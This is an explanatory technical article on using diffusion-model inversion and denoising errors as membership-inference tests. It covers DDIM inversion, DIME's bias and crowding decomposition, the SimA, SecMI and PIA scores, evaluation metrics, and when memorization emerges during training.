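# Diffusion inversion error as a test of whether an image was in the training set

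## How diffusion inversion works and what the test is meant to show

Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Imagen generate an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Diffusion inversion starts from a finished image and looks for the noise from which the model would generate it. Most work on inversion has been for photo editing, because someone who has the starting noise for a photograph can generate the photograph again with one detail changed.

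Inversion is rarely exact, and its error varies from image to image. Training reduces a model's mistakes on its training images, so those images may have lower inversion error than others, and a low error might be evidence that an image was in the training set. Developers seldom publish what a training set contains. Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, name several groups with reason to find out, including patients whose scans a medical model may have used, artists, and auditors checking whether a company honoured a deletion request.

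Researchers call this task membership inference, and Do and Alabi set it up as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the image was not in the training set (a non-member), and the alternative is that it was (a member). The tester computes a score from the image and the model and rejects the null hypothesis when the score falls below a threshold. Inversion error is one possible score.

### Adding noise and removing it

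Take a clean image x₀, which is a long list of pixel values, and a noise map ε of the same size, with each entry drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The noised image at noise level t is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ ("alpha-bar") falls from 1 at t = 0, where the image is clean, to almost 0 at t = T (often 1,000), where the image is almost all noise. When ᾱₜ = 0.5, image and noise each have a weight of about 0.71. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, write plain α for this quantity, while other papers use α for the factor between one level and the next, so that ᾱₜ is the product of all the factors up to t. Code that mixes the two conventions will run without an error message but produce the wrong noise.

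A neural network receives xₜ and t and predicts the noise. Call its prediction ε̂(xₜ, t). Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce

‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

averaged over training images, noise levels and draws of ε. This loss comes from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), which simplified an earlier objective by dropping its weights, with the effect that lightly noised images count for less. Computed for one image at one noise level, the same quantity is that image's denoising error.

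A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the clean image, because the noising formula ties the two together:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂(xₜ, t)) / √ᾱₜ

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats noise prediction and clean-image prediction as equivalent. However, the squared error in the clean image equals the squared error in the noise multiplied by (1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ, which is close to zero for light noise and very large for heavy noise. Both errors rank a set of images in the same order at a single noise level, but the rankings may differ when the errors are averaged over many levels.

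The original sampler adds a little fresh noise after each denoising step, so one starting point can lead to many different images. The DDIM sampler, which Song and colleagues introduced, leaves the fresh noise out. At each step it estimates the clean image and then noises that estimate back to the next lower level, using the predicted noise:

xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε̂(xₜ, t)

Applying this rule repeatedly from x_T down to x₀ makes the final image a fixed function of the starting noise. The sampler can skip levels, in which case t − 1 means the next level on a shorter list. Song and colleagues ran the same trained network with step counts from 10 to 1,000.

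### Running the sampler backwards

If the starting noise fixes the image, one can try to work back from the image to the noise. Rearranging the DDIM step gives

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · (xₜ₋₁ − √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε̂(xₜ, t)) / √ᾱₜ₋₁ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂(xₜ, t)

The equation is exact, but nobody can evaluate it directly, because the unknown xₜ also stands on the right-hand side, inside the network. DDIM inversion gets round this with an approximation:

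ε̂(xₜ, t) ≈ ε̂(xₜ₋₁, t)

The formula above assumes that the network would predict nearly the same noise at two neighbouring points on the path. Song and colleagues justify this by showing that DDIM sampling amounts to Euler's method, which follows a smooth curve in short straight segments. If the segments are short enough, the curve can be followed in either direction. Some published formulas give the network the noise level that the step moves to, as above, while others give it the level that the step leaves. This difference matters when comparing scores.

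Reconstruction error is the distance between an original image and the image produced by inverting it to noise and then generating from that noise. Song and colleagues measured it on test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small photographs, using a model that had not trained on them. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the mean squared error was 0.014 for 10 steps in each direction, 0.0023 for 50 steps and 0.0001 for 500 or more. On the usual 256-level scale, that is a typical error of about 30 levels at 10 steps and two or three levels at 500. Changing only the number of steps changed the mean squared error by a factor of roughly a hundred, so reconstruction errors are comparable only when the step counts match.

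A small reconstruction error does not show that the inversion found the right noise. In *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026) tested this by inverting images they had generated from known noise. On a model of celebrity faces, plain DDIM inversion gave a mean squared error of 0.029 in the image and 0.80 in the noise. A more careful method made the reconstruction almost perfect, with an image error of 0.00002, but its noise error was 0.88, and a blank noise map would score about 1. On models of bedrooms and churches, the careful method reduced both errors, so the mismatch depends on the model and data, but the face result is enough to show that good reconstruction does not guarantee correct inversion.

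Zeng and colleagues trace the problem to the first few inversion steps, close to t = 0, where the approximation is poor even with 1,000 steps. They do not explain why. The low weight that the training loss gives to lightly noised images may contribute, but their experiments do not test this.

### Latents, prompts and guidance

Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent. An autoencoder, a separate pair of networks, compresses the image into this smaller array, z₀ = E(x₀), and its decoder turns the finished latent back into an image. All the formulas above hold with z in place of x. The tester must choose where to measure the reconstruction error. Pixel distance includes the detail that the autoencoder loses, which has nothing to do with the diffusion model. *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models* (Mokady, Hertz and colleagues,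 2023) plots the autoencoder's own reconstruction as a separate reference line. Distance between latents excludes that loss. A third option is to measure distance between perceptual embeddings, the outputs of a network that places similar-looking images close together.

Text adds another input. A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding C, a block of numbers that the diffusion network receives along with z and t. To make the image follow the prompt more closely, the sampler normally runs the network twice at each step, once with C and once with ∅, the embedding of an empty text, and extrapolates:

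ε̃ = w · ε̂(zₜ, t, C) + (1 − w) · ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅)

This is classifier-free guidance, and w is the guidance scale. At Stable Diffusion's default of w = 7.5, the sampler takes 7.5 times the prompted prediction and subtracts 6.5 times the unprompted one, which amplifies small errors in either prediction. According to Mokady and colleagues, DDIM inversion's accumulated error is negligible without text conditioning, but guidance magnifies it until the reconstruction shows visible artifacts and the recovered noise may no longer look Gaussian.

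When a tester supplies the empty text, called the null prompt, C equals ∅, so the two predictions coincide and the guidance scale drops out of the formula. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Image-Level Memorization Detection via Inversion-Based Inference Perturbation*, invert with the null prompt for this reason and because the owner of a picture usually does not know which caption accompanied it in the training data. A test that uses the training caption also measures how strongly that caption leads the model to that image.

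### Three ways to invert an image

Running the sampler backwards is the fastest inversion method. Zeng and colleagues timed this method, plain DDIM inversion, at about 1.5 seconds per image on one graphics card with 50 steps. Fixed-point iteration refines the result by inserting the current estimate of xₜ into the right-hand side of the exact equation, taking the output as the new estimate, and repeating. With ten rounds per step, this took 15 seconds. The experiment on faces used fixed-point iteration as its careful method.

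Optimizing the noise means adjusting the noise map by gradient descent until the model's output matches the target. Zeng and colleagues used this only for the first inversion step, with 1,000 adjustments, and used fixed-point iteration after that. The combination took 76 seconds and cut the noise error on faces to 0.24. Gradient descent gave very poor results on later steps, and they could not establish why. *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2024) optimizes a distribution of noise maps instead of a single one. Once samples from that distribution reproduce the target image, the score is the distance between the distribution and ordinary Gaussian noise. A small distance means that ordinary noise needs little adjustment to reproduce the image.

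Null-text inversion changes the text input and leaves the noise alone. Mokady and colleagues first run DDIM inversion with w = 1 and record the latent at every noise level. They then generate with w = 7.5, adjusting the null embedding at each step until the new latent is close to the recorded one. The reconstruction is nearly perfect, but *Lightning-Fast Image Inversion and Editing for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that the embeddings stored for 50 steps contain nearly 3 million parameters per image. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has only 786,432 values. With almost four times as many adjustable numbers as pixel values, a successful reconstruction is little evidence of whether the image was in the training set, so any evidence has to come from how much adjustment the image needed. *Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) avoids the optimization by replacing the null embedding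 with the prompt's own embedding, which makes the two predictions equal and so switches guidance off.

These methods need different kinds of access to the model. DDIM inversion and fixed-point iteration need only the network's noise predictions for inputs the tester chooses, while gradient descent needs the weights. A customer of a commercial service that turns prompts into pictures has neither, and cannot set the starting noise. Outsiders can therefore run an inversion test on a model with published weights, such as Stable Diffusion, but need the operator's cooperation to test a closed service.

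### Represented, in the training set, or memorized

A tester might cite a low reconstruction error as evidence for any of three claims. The first is that the model can represent the image, meaning that there is some noise from which the model generates the image or something very close to it. The second is that the image was a member, meaning that it was in the training set. The third is that the image is memorized, meaning that it was in the training set and the model can reproduce it nearly exactly when generating.

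In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) make the last claim precise. An image x is extractable if an efficient algorithm with access to the model, but not to x, outputs an image within a distance δ of x. They measure distance as the root mean square difference between pixel values, scaled from 0 to 1. An extractable image counts as memorized at level k if at most k training images lie within δ of it, so k distinguishes a photograph that occurs once from a logo that occurs thousands of times. When they prompted Stable Diffusion with the name of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, it produced an image at a distance of 0.031 from her portrait in the training set. A prompt for a photograph of Barack Obama produced a clearly recognizable picture of him, but it does not count as an extracted training image because the four nearest training images were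 all more than 0.3 away.

The clause "not given x" matters because the tester supplies x at the start of an inversion test. Even an accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the model would produce x for someone who didn't already have it.

The weakest of the claims is that the model can represent an image. This does not imply that the image was in the training set, since the model reconstructed the CIFAR-10 test images to within two or three brightness levels without having trained on them.

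Membership does not imply memorization either. Nasr and colleagues took the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set, used their captions as prompts and generated 500 pictures for each, 175 million in all. Across this model and Google's Imagen they recovered somewhat more than a hundred near-identical copies. All 350,000 images were members, and the search favoured those most likely to be reproduced, yet the model reproduced fewer than one in a thousand. If an image never appeared among its 500 samples, a sound membership test should still flag it, but a sound memorization test probably should not. The image could still be memorized because, as Ma and colleagues point out, its absence from a batch of samples does not prove that no other noise or prompt would produce it.

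The harder case is a file that was never in the training set but scores like a member. Suppose the training set contains hundreds of copies of a press photograph, and the model has memorized it. The photographer has another version of the shot, cropped slightly differently and saved again, that was not in the dataset. The model's output lies within δ of this version, so it is extractable under the definition above, and its inversion score will be about as low as the published version's. A tester would be right to report that the model can reproduce the picture but wrong to report that this file was a member, and the score gives no way to tell the two claims apart. This can happen even without exact duplicates, since Do and Alabi describe how an unseen image in a dense cluster of similar training images can pass for a member on a measure of reconstruction error.

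Membership and memorization are different claims, so a score that works well for one can fail for the other. Every accuracy figure therefore needs a statement of which images were used as positives and which as negatives.

### AUC and the true-positive rate at 1% false positives

Papers on this subject often report two figures. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive above a randomly chosen negative. A perfect score has an AUC of 1, and chance gives 0.5. The true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate (TPR at 1% FPR) is the share of positives the test finds when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags at most 1% of negatives.

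The invented errors below show how far they can diverge. Lower means more likely to be a member.

| Image | Truth | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | member | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 2 | member | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 3 | member | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 4 | member | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 5 | non-member | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 6 | non-member | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 7 | non-member | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 8 | non-member | 0.08 | 0.07 |
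| 9 | non-member | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Four members and five non-members make 20 pairs. Under score A, each member has a lower error than four of the five non-members, which gives 16 correct pairs and an AUC of 0.80. Under score B, three members have lower errors than all five non-members and the fourth has a lower error than one, which also gives 16 correct pairs and an AUC of 0.80. The scores differ when the false positive rate is limited to 1%. With only five non-members, one false flag is a rate of 20%, so the limit allows none. Score A then identifies no members, because a non-member has the lowest error, while score B identifies three of the four.

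The AUC may be good enough for studying how much a model leaks on average. It is the wrong figure for a dispute over one image because it also counts correct rankings in the middle of the score range, where nobody would make an accusation. An accuser relies on an extremely low score, so what matters is how often images outside the training set score that low. Do and Alabi report TPR at 1% FPR for the same reason. They say a claim about an individual image is defensible only if false positives are rare, however well the test performs on average.

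Jiang and colleagues tested null-prompt DDIM inversion on Stable Diffusion v1.4, using 152 memorized training images as positives and 1,200 training images that the model does not reproduce as negatives. The AUC was 0.938, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged no more than 12 of the negatives, the test found only 59 of the memorized images (38.8%). The results were almost the same with 1,200 images from outside the training set as negatives, at 0.943 and 39.5%. Because the positives in both comparisons were memorized images, these results don't measure how well inversion error would identify training images that the model has not memorized.

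## Why a training image may reconstruct better than an unseen one

Training lowers a network's denoising error on its training images. To find out how large their advantage over unseen images could become, one can work out which denoiser would have the lowest possible training loss and see how it treats each kind of image. Do and Alabi take this approach in deriving DIME, their membership test.

The theory concerns the estimate of the clean image at a single noise level. Inverting an image and then regenerating it chains many such estimates, and with small enough steps this reproduces almost any image. The theory therefore applies more directly to denoising error than to reconstruction error.

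### The best denoiser for a finite training set

Call the training images x₁, …, xₙ, and write σ for √(1 − ᾱₜ), the weight of the noise at level t. Training image xᵢ can produce a noised image g with exactly one noise map:

(g − √ᾱₜ · xᵢ) / σ

The Gaussian density is higher for shorter noise maps, so training images close to g are more likely sources than distant ones. If each image was equally likely beforehand, the probability that g came from xᵢ is

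rᵢ(g) = exp(−‖g − √ᾱₜ · xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖g − √ᾱₜ · xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

This is a softmax over negative squared distances. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and nearer images get more.

The network gives the same output for g whichever image it came from. The single output with the lowest average squared error is the weighted mean of the possible noise maps:

ε̂*(g, t) = Σᵢ rᵢ(g) · (g − √ᾱₜ · xᵢ) / σ

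Putting this into the formula for the clean-image estimate cancels g and leaves

x̂₀ = Σᵢ rᵢ(g) · xᵢ

For any input image, the ideal denoiser's estimate is a weighted average of training images. *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models* (Rao, Qu and Moyer, 2025) bases a membership test on this average.

Suppose, for example, that the training set consists of two one-pixel images with values 0 and 3, that σ is 0.5, and that the scaling factor √ᾱₜ is 1. (With a real noise schedule, the weights depend on σ/√ᾱₜ in the way they depend on σ here.) The tester enters each candidate without adding noise, so g is the candidate itself.

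For the member 0, the squared distances to the training points are 0 and 9, so the exponents are 0 and −18. Almost all the weight falls on 0, and the estimate is 0 to seven decimal places. For the unseen point 1, the squared distances are 1 and 4, so the exponents are −2 and −8. The training point 3 gets a weight of 1/(1 + e⁶), or about 0.0025. The denoiser's estimate is therefore about 0.007, which is almost the nearest training point, 0, and the error is about 0.99.

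Heavier noise can reverse the ranking. With σ = 2, the member 0 gets an estimate of 0.74, an error of 0.74, while the unseen point 1 gets an estimate of 1.22, an error of 0.22. Both estimates move towards the training average of 1.5, and the unseen point happens to lie closer to it.

Do and Alabi prove that as the noise approaches zero, the nearest training image gets all the weight, unless two are tied for nearest. With real images this happens at much heavier noise than the one-pixel example suggests, because small differences add up over thousands of pixel values. For example, an unseen colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values between −1 and 1. If its nearest training image differs from it by 0.30 per value (root mean square) and the next nearest by 0.31, the nearest still gets about 12,000 times the weight of the next when image and noise are mixed in equal parts. *On the Edge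 of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a general bound for noised training images, in which the weight on all the other images shrinks exponentially with the number of pixel values.

### Bias and crowding

Even with the ideal denoiser, an accurate estimate does not prove that an image was in the training set. Do and Alabi give a counterexample with training points at −1 and 1 and an unseen point at 0. The training points are equally far from 0, so each gets a weight of one half and the estimate is exactly 0, which means the unseen point has no error at any noise level.

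Their solution is to measure the candidate's distance from the individual training images as well as from their average. Suppose someone draws a training image at random, with probabilities rᵢ. Its expected squared distance from the candidate x splits exactly into two parts (leaving out a scaling factor that is the same for every image):

Σᵢ rᵢ ‖xᵢ − x‖² = ‖x̂₀ − x‖² + Σᵢ rᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̂₀‖²

The first part is the squared bias, which measures how far the blended estimate is from the candidate. The second is crowding, which measures how widely the images in the blend spread around their average. With σ = 0.5, the examples above have the following values.

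| Training points | Candidate | Estimate | Squared bias | Crowding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | 0 (member) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0 and 3 | 1 (unseen) | 0.007 | 0.985 | 0.022 | 1.007 |
| −1 and 1 | 0 (unseen) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Bias alone misses the last candidate, while the total separates both unseen points from the member.

A tester doesn't have the training images and so cannot compute either part directly. DIME estimates both from the network's outputs:

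1. Enter the scaled candidate g = √ᾱₜ · x without noise, and record the predicted noise.
2. Draw a random pattern z in which every entry is +1 or −1, and enter g + γσz, where γ is a small step size. Do this q times with fresh patterns.
3. Average the lengths of the q predicted noise maps. Call the result B̂.
4. For each pattern, subtract the prediction in step 1 from the new one, multiply the difference by z entry by entry, add up the products and divide by γσ. Call the average V̂.

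B̂ measures bias because the candidate went in without noise, so whatever noise the ideal denoiser predicts is the candidate's displacement from the blend, divided by σ. V̂ measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the input. For the ideal denoiser it is approximately

V̂ ≈ d/σ − V/σ³

where d is the number of pixel values and V is the crowding. At the member 0 in the first example, a small push leaves the estimate where it was, so the whole push shows up as predicted noise and V̂ is about 2. At the unseen point between −1 and 1, a push to the right moves the estimate even further right, and V̂ is about −6. The bias is zero in both cases.

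The final score is cos φ · B̂² + sin φ · V̂, where the angle φ sets the relative weights, and a low score indicates a member. Because V̂ falls as crowding rises, it needs a negative weight to match the theory, which gives the combination σ²B̂² − σ³V̂. If the search for φ is limited to positive weights, crowding lowers the score and so counts as evidence of membership.

Do and Alabi choose φ, γ and the noise level by trying many values on half of their labelled images, and report results on the other half. The test uses only q + 1 network evaluations per image, but tuning it this way requires some images known to be in the training set and some known not to be.

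### How well DIME identifies members

Do and Alabi compared DIME with four earlier scores on five models. The strongest earlier score was generally SimA-MC, from Rao and colleagues, which averages the length of the predicted noise over several noised copies of the image. The table shows the results when DIME uses 31 network evaluations and SimA-MC uses 30.

| Training data | AUC, SimA-MC | AUC, DIME | TPR at 1% FPR, SimA-MC | TPR at 1% FPR, DIME |
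|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.939 | 16.1% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.910 | 0.919 | 18.9% | 24.8% |
| STL10-U | 0.992 | 0.998 | 79.8% | 98.0% |
| CelebA | 0.830 | 0.863 | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.875 | 0.927 | 1.9% | 15.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the AUC barely changes, but DIME identifies three times as many members at the strict threshold. It needs only two evaluations to identify 30.9% of members. The gains on CIFAR-100 and CelebA are much smaller.

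The ImageNet comparison is less reliable. SimA-MC identified 9.3% of members with 10 evaluations but 1.9% with 30, so the figures at this threshold are unstable; 9.3% is the fairer figure to compare with DIME's 15.3%. The non-members also came from ImageNetV2, a separately collected set of photographs, so some of the measured accuracy may reflect differences between the two collections.

It is unclear whether crowding explains the improvement. Rao and colleagues knew that a point midway between training images could pass for a member, but they expected few such images in practice. The average of two photographs is usually not a plausible photograph. The calculation with 3,072 pixel values also suggests that such cases are rare, since one training image gets nearly all the weight unless two are almost exactly equally near. For most images, then, the ideal denoiser's crowding should be close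 to zero at low noise. Do and Alabi also found an advantage for DIME with the exact ideal denoiser, but on small, low-dimensional artificial datasets, where near-ties are more common.

Another possibility is that V̂ reflects how trained networks behave around their training images. In *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026) measured a closely related quantity, the extent to which a network's denoising directions point inward from all sides of an image. In their trained networks, this inward pull became stronger around training images than around unseen ones. That would raise V̂ for members even where crowding has no effect. The comparison between DIME and SimA-MC also does not isolate the contribution of V̂, because DIME tunes its step size while SimA-MC uses the ordinary amount of noise for each level.

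Another experiment also suggests that these scores depend on how much individual images influence the model. Do and Alabi trained models on 1,000 CelebA photographs for 500 passes, and no person appeared in both the member and non-member sets. DIME identified 22.4% of members at 1% FPR on the ordinary model. They then used DP-SGD, a training method that limits how much any one image can affect the model, at privacy budgets of 1, 4 and 10 (lower is stricter). No score identified more than 1.8% of members at any budget, and every AUC was close to 0.5.

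The formal guarantee explains only part of this collapse. At 1% FPR, it limits the TPR to about 2.7% for a budget of 1 and 55% for a budget of 4, and it sets no useful limit for a budget of 10. The training method evidently suppressed the signal much more than it guarantees.

### Why trained networks depart from the ideal

If real networks matched the ideal denoiser, they would be useless as generators because every output would be a copy of a training image. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) explains that, early in generation, the noisy image is slightly closer to some training images than to others. The denoiser moves it towards those images, which increases their weight, and the process ends at a single training image. The search for copies in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* showed that Stable Diffusion's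 outputs are rarely copies.

Do and Alabi justify the ideal by noting that a neural network can approximate any continuous function. This means suitable weights exist for a large enough network, but training may not find them, and the function is very hard to fit at low noise. With training points −1 and 1, the ideal estimate switches from one to the other as the input crosses 0, and the switch becomes a sudden jump as the noise vanishes. A training set of photographs has such a boundary between every pair of neighbouring images. Do and Alabi report that real networks don't capture these jumps well, and that their test tends to work best at low noise levels but not the very lowest.

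Larger networks may follow the theory more closely. As the theory predicts, DIME worked best at the earliest noise levels on the ImageNet model, which has about 550 million parameters. The noise level made little difference on the other models, which have about 35 million. Do and Alabi attribute this difference to model size, though the ImageNet model also used larger images and class labels.

A trained network's error also depends on how complex the image is, whereas the ideal denoiser reproduces an isolated training image at low noise regardless of its complexity. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that with a trained network, a simple unseen image can have a lower loss than a complex training image. A low error may therefore reflect a plain background more than membership.

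The ideal denoiser described so far is the best one for a particular list of training images. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) distinguishes it from the best denoiser for the population those images came from. A network that had learned the population's denoiser would not systematically treat a training image differently from a similar unseen one. Trained networks fall somewhere between the two denoisers, and where they fall changes during training.

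### When the gap opens during training

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, followed this change in networks trained on 128 to 32,768 CelebA faces, reduced to greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels. At intervals they measured the loss at one low noise level on the training images and on 2,048 unseen ones. They also generated 10,000 images and counted one as a copy if it was less than a third as far from the nearest training image as from the second nearest.

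The generated faces reached their best quality after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of how many images the network had trained on. Copies of training images appeared later. Their number began to rise at around 300 steps per training image, so a larger training set delayed them proportionally. With 1,024 training images, none of the generated images were copies after 190,000 steps, but 47% were after 1.62 million steps.

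The losses behaved similarly. Training and test loss were almost identical at first, so the network performed about equally well on members and non-members. Then the test loss rose while the training loss kept falling. This split also came later for larger training sets, and always before the copies appeared.

With 32,768 images, the two losses were still close after 11 million steps, or about 336 steps per image, which is past the point where copies began to appear with smaller sets. A larger training set therefore seems to shrink the gap as well as delay it. Bonnaire and colleagues argue that when the training set exceeds some size, which depends on the network, the network cannot fit the individual images however long it trains.

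The number of passes over the training data is not enough to predict whether a membership test will work, because the size of the training set also affects when a network begins copying. Most of these runs used batches of 512 images, so a network with a larger training set processed each image less often in the same number of steps. To separate the two effects, Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks on 128 to 512 images and used all of them at every step. After any given number of steps, each network had processed each of its images equally often, yet the networks with more images still began copying later, in proportion to the size of the set.

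Bonnaire and colleagues attribute this to networks learning smooth patterns quickly and sharp ones slowly. The broad features of faces are common to the whole training set, so learning them reduces the error on every face. The ideal denoiser differs in pulling sharply towards each individual training image, which takes longer to learn. For a simplified network in which only the last layer learns, they derived mathematically how long the fast and slow phases of training last. In the fast phase, training and test loss fall together. In the slow phase, which lengthens in proportion to the number of training images, the training loss falls and the test loss rises.

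Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, reached the same scaling with a different simplified model. Roughly, the pull towards one image affects only that image's 1/n share of the total loss, so learning it takes about n times as long.

Favero and colleagues also tested much larger networks, with about 500 million parameters, on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. Training and validation loss again separated after a time roughly proportional to the number of images. They also trained two networks on non-overlapping sets of 2,048 CelebA faces and generated images from the same starting noise. Before the losses separated, the two networks produced nearly identical faces. At that stage, a membership test has almost nothing to detect, because the model barely depends on which images it was trained on.

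The figure of 300 steps per image does not apply to other models. Bonnaire and colleagues found that wider networks began copying sooner, and that the Adam optimizer, which most developers use, took far fewer steps than the plain gradient descent in their main experiments. Favero and colleagues' network began copying its 16,384 training images within 16 steps per image. If the proportional scaling holds for very large datasets, a model trained on each image only once should show little or no gap between training images and unseen ones.

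Verma and colleagues measured the order of events more closely, using 1,024 CelebA faces. The loss on unseen images reached its lowest point at 45,000 steps and then rose. By 65,000 steps, the inward pull around training images was distinguishable from that around unseen ones. The first copies appeared at 90,000 steps, and copies exceeded 1% of generated images only at 155,000. A model can therefore contain evidence of membership before it produces any copies in normal generation.

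Some training images could be recovered before ordinary generation produced many copies. At one stage of training on 4,096 faces, only 0.1% of generated images were copies. Verma and colleagues added a little noise to the generated images, denoised them, and repeated this 500 times. More than 30% of the resulting images matched training images. Counting copies among ordinary samples can therefore greatly understate what a model has stored.

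In the same experiments, Verma and colleagues found that the inward pull around a model's own generated images closely followed the pull around its training images. A tester with no known members could therefore check whether a model has a gap by comparing its generated images with unseen images from the same source as the training data. If the two groups score alike, a test based on this quantity is unlikely to work on that model. A difference is harder to interpret, because generated images can also differ from photographs in ways unrelated to membership, and Verma and colleagues established the match only on small models.

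## Scoring an image by the model's denoising errors

A tester can check whether a network's individual noise predictions differ between training images and unseen ones, without regenerating the image. These tests take between one and about a dozen network evaluations per image, whereas inverting and regenerating an image with 50 steps in each direction takes 100.

Researchers proposed most of these tests in 2023. That year's most striking results came from over-trained models, which had made hundreds or thousands of passes over a small dataset. These results help locate the noise levels that separate members from non-members, but they are poor evidence of how well the tests work on a model trained on millions of images.

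### Thresholding the training loss

The simplest score is the denoising error of an image x at one noise level t, the same quantity that training reduces:

Loss(x, t) = ‖ε − ε̂(√ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε, t)‖

If the error is below a threshold, the image counts as a member. Each random draw of ε costs one evaluation.

Matsumoto, Miura and Yanai (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*, tried this on models trained on 12,000, 6,000 and 600 images. They kept the total amount of training the same, so the models with fewer images trained on each image more times.

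| Training images | Passes | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, CelebA | TPR at 1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 1% FPR, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 500 | 0.552 | 0.635 | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| 6,000 | 1,000 | 0.801 | 0.973 | 5.7% | 65.3% |
| 600 | 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% | 100% |

The same score identifies training images perfectly for the smallest training set but is close to guessing for the largest, even though 500 passes is a lot of training.

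Hu and Pang (2023), in *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models*, found a similar decline. They trained a model on 1,000 photographs of faces for up to 500,000 steps, then computed the loss at all 1,000 noise levels for the 1,000 members and as many non-members. At t = 200, the loss separated the two groups perfectly. At t = 600, where the image has a weight of about 0.16 in the mixture and a person can no longer recognize it, the test still found 18.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. When they increased the training set to 30,000 images, the test at t = 200 found about 15% of members at a 10% false positive rate, where guessing would find 10%. The number of training steps was the same, so the number of steps per image fell from 500 to about 17.

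### Replacing the random noise

The loss depends on the randomly drawn noise as well as on the image. Three later scores avoid this randomness by making the noise a fixed function of the image or leaving it out.

Duan, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?*, introduced SecMI, which uses the deterministic steps of DDIM:

1. Run DDIM inversion from the clean image up to noise level t, and call the result x̃ₜ.
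2. Take one more inversion step, to the next level.
3. Take one denoising step back to level t.
4. Measure the squared distance between the result and x̃ₜ.

Duan and colleagues call this distance the t-error. They set t to 100 and used levels 10 apart, so reaching x̃ₜ takes ten model evaluations, and the steps up and back take two more. They report that the test still works with three evaluations in total.

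Substituting the DDIM formulas into steps 2 and 3 shows what SecMI measures. Most terms cancel, and the difference between the result and x̃ₜ is

cₜ · (ε̂(x̃ₜ, t) − ε̂(x̃ₜ₊₁, t + 1))

where cₜ depends on the noise levels but not on the image. At a fixed level, SecMI therefore ranks images by how much the predicted noise changes over one step of the inversion path. DDIM inversion works by assuming that this change is close to zero, so SecMI measures the inversion error of a single step.

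Duan and colleagues justify the score by proving that the t-error approaches the model's true error at that step as the model's denoising loss goes to zero. In that limit both errors vanish for every image, so the proof gives little reason to expect them to rank images the same way in an imperfect network, and the support for SecMI is mainly experimental.

PIA, which Kong and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the network's own first prediction as the noise. As Rao and colleagues describe it, the tester enters the clean image at level 0, mixes the predicted noise back into the image, and has the network predict again at level t:

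ε₀ = ε̂(x, 0)

PIA(x, t) = ‖ε₀ − ε̂(√ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε₀, t)‖

A single long DDIM inversion step from the clean image to level t would produce exactly this mixture. PIA therefore also compares noise predictions at two points on an inversion path, but the path is much cruder and the method needs only two evaluations. The network may not have been trained at level 0, which could weaken the method, though Rao and colleagues note that networks can usually extrapolate from nearby levels.

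SimA, which Rao and colleagues introduced in 2025, is simpler still. The tester enters the clean image at level t and takes the length of the predicted noise:

SimA(x, t) = ‖ε̂(x, t)‖

An image can be scored by the length of the noise vector the model predicts for it, which takes one evaluation of the model. For an ideal denoiser, this vector points from a weighted average of nearby training images to the input, and its length grows with the distance between them. At low noise levels, the vector should therefore be shorter for a training image than for an unseen one.

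Rao and colleagues describe SimA as the training loss with ε set to zero, and argue that zero is the natural choice because it is the mean and the most likely value of the noise. However, the network almost never receives noise near zero in training, because a random noise map for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 entries and a length very close to 55. As with SecMI, the better argument for SimA is how well it performs.

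There is also a small flaw in the formula. In training, the network receives images that have been scaled down by √ᾱₜ, but SimA enters the image at full strength. Even for a training image, the ideal denoiser then predicts some noise:

‖ε̂*(x, t)‖ ≈ (1 − √ᾱₜ) / √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ‖x‖

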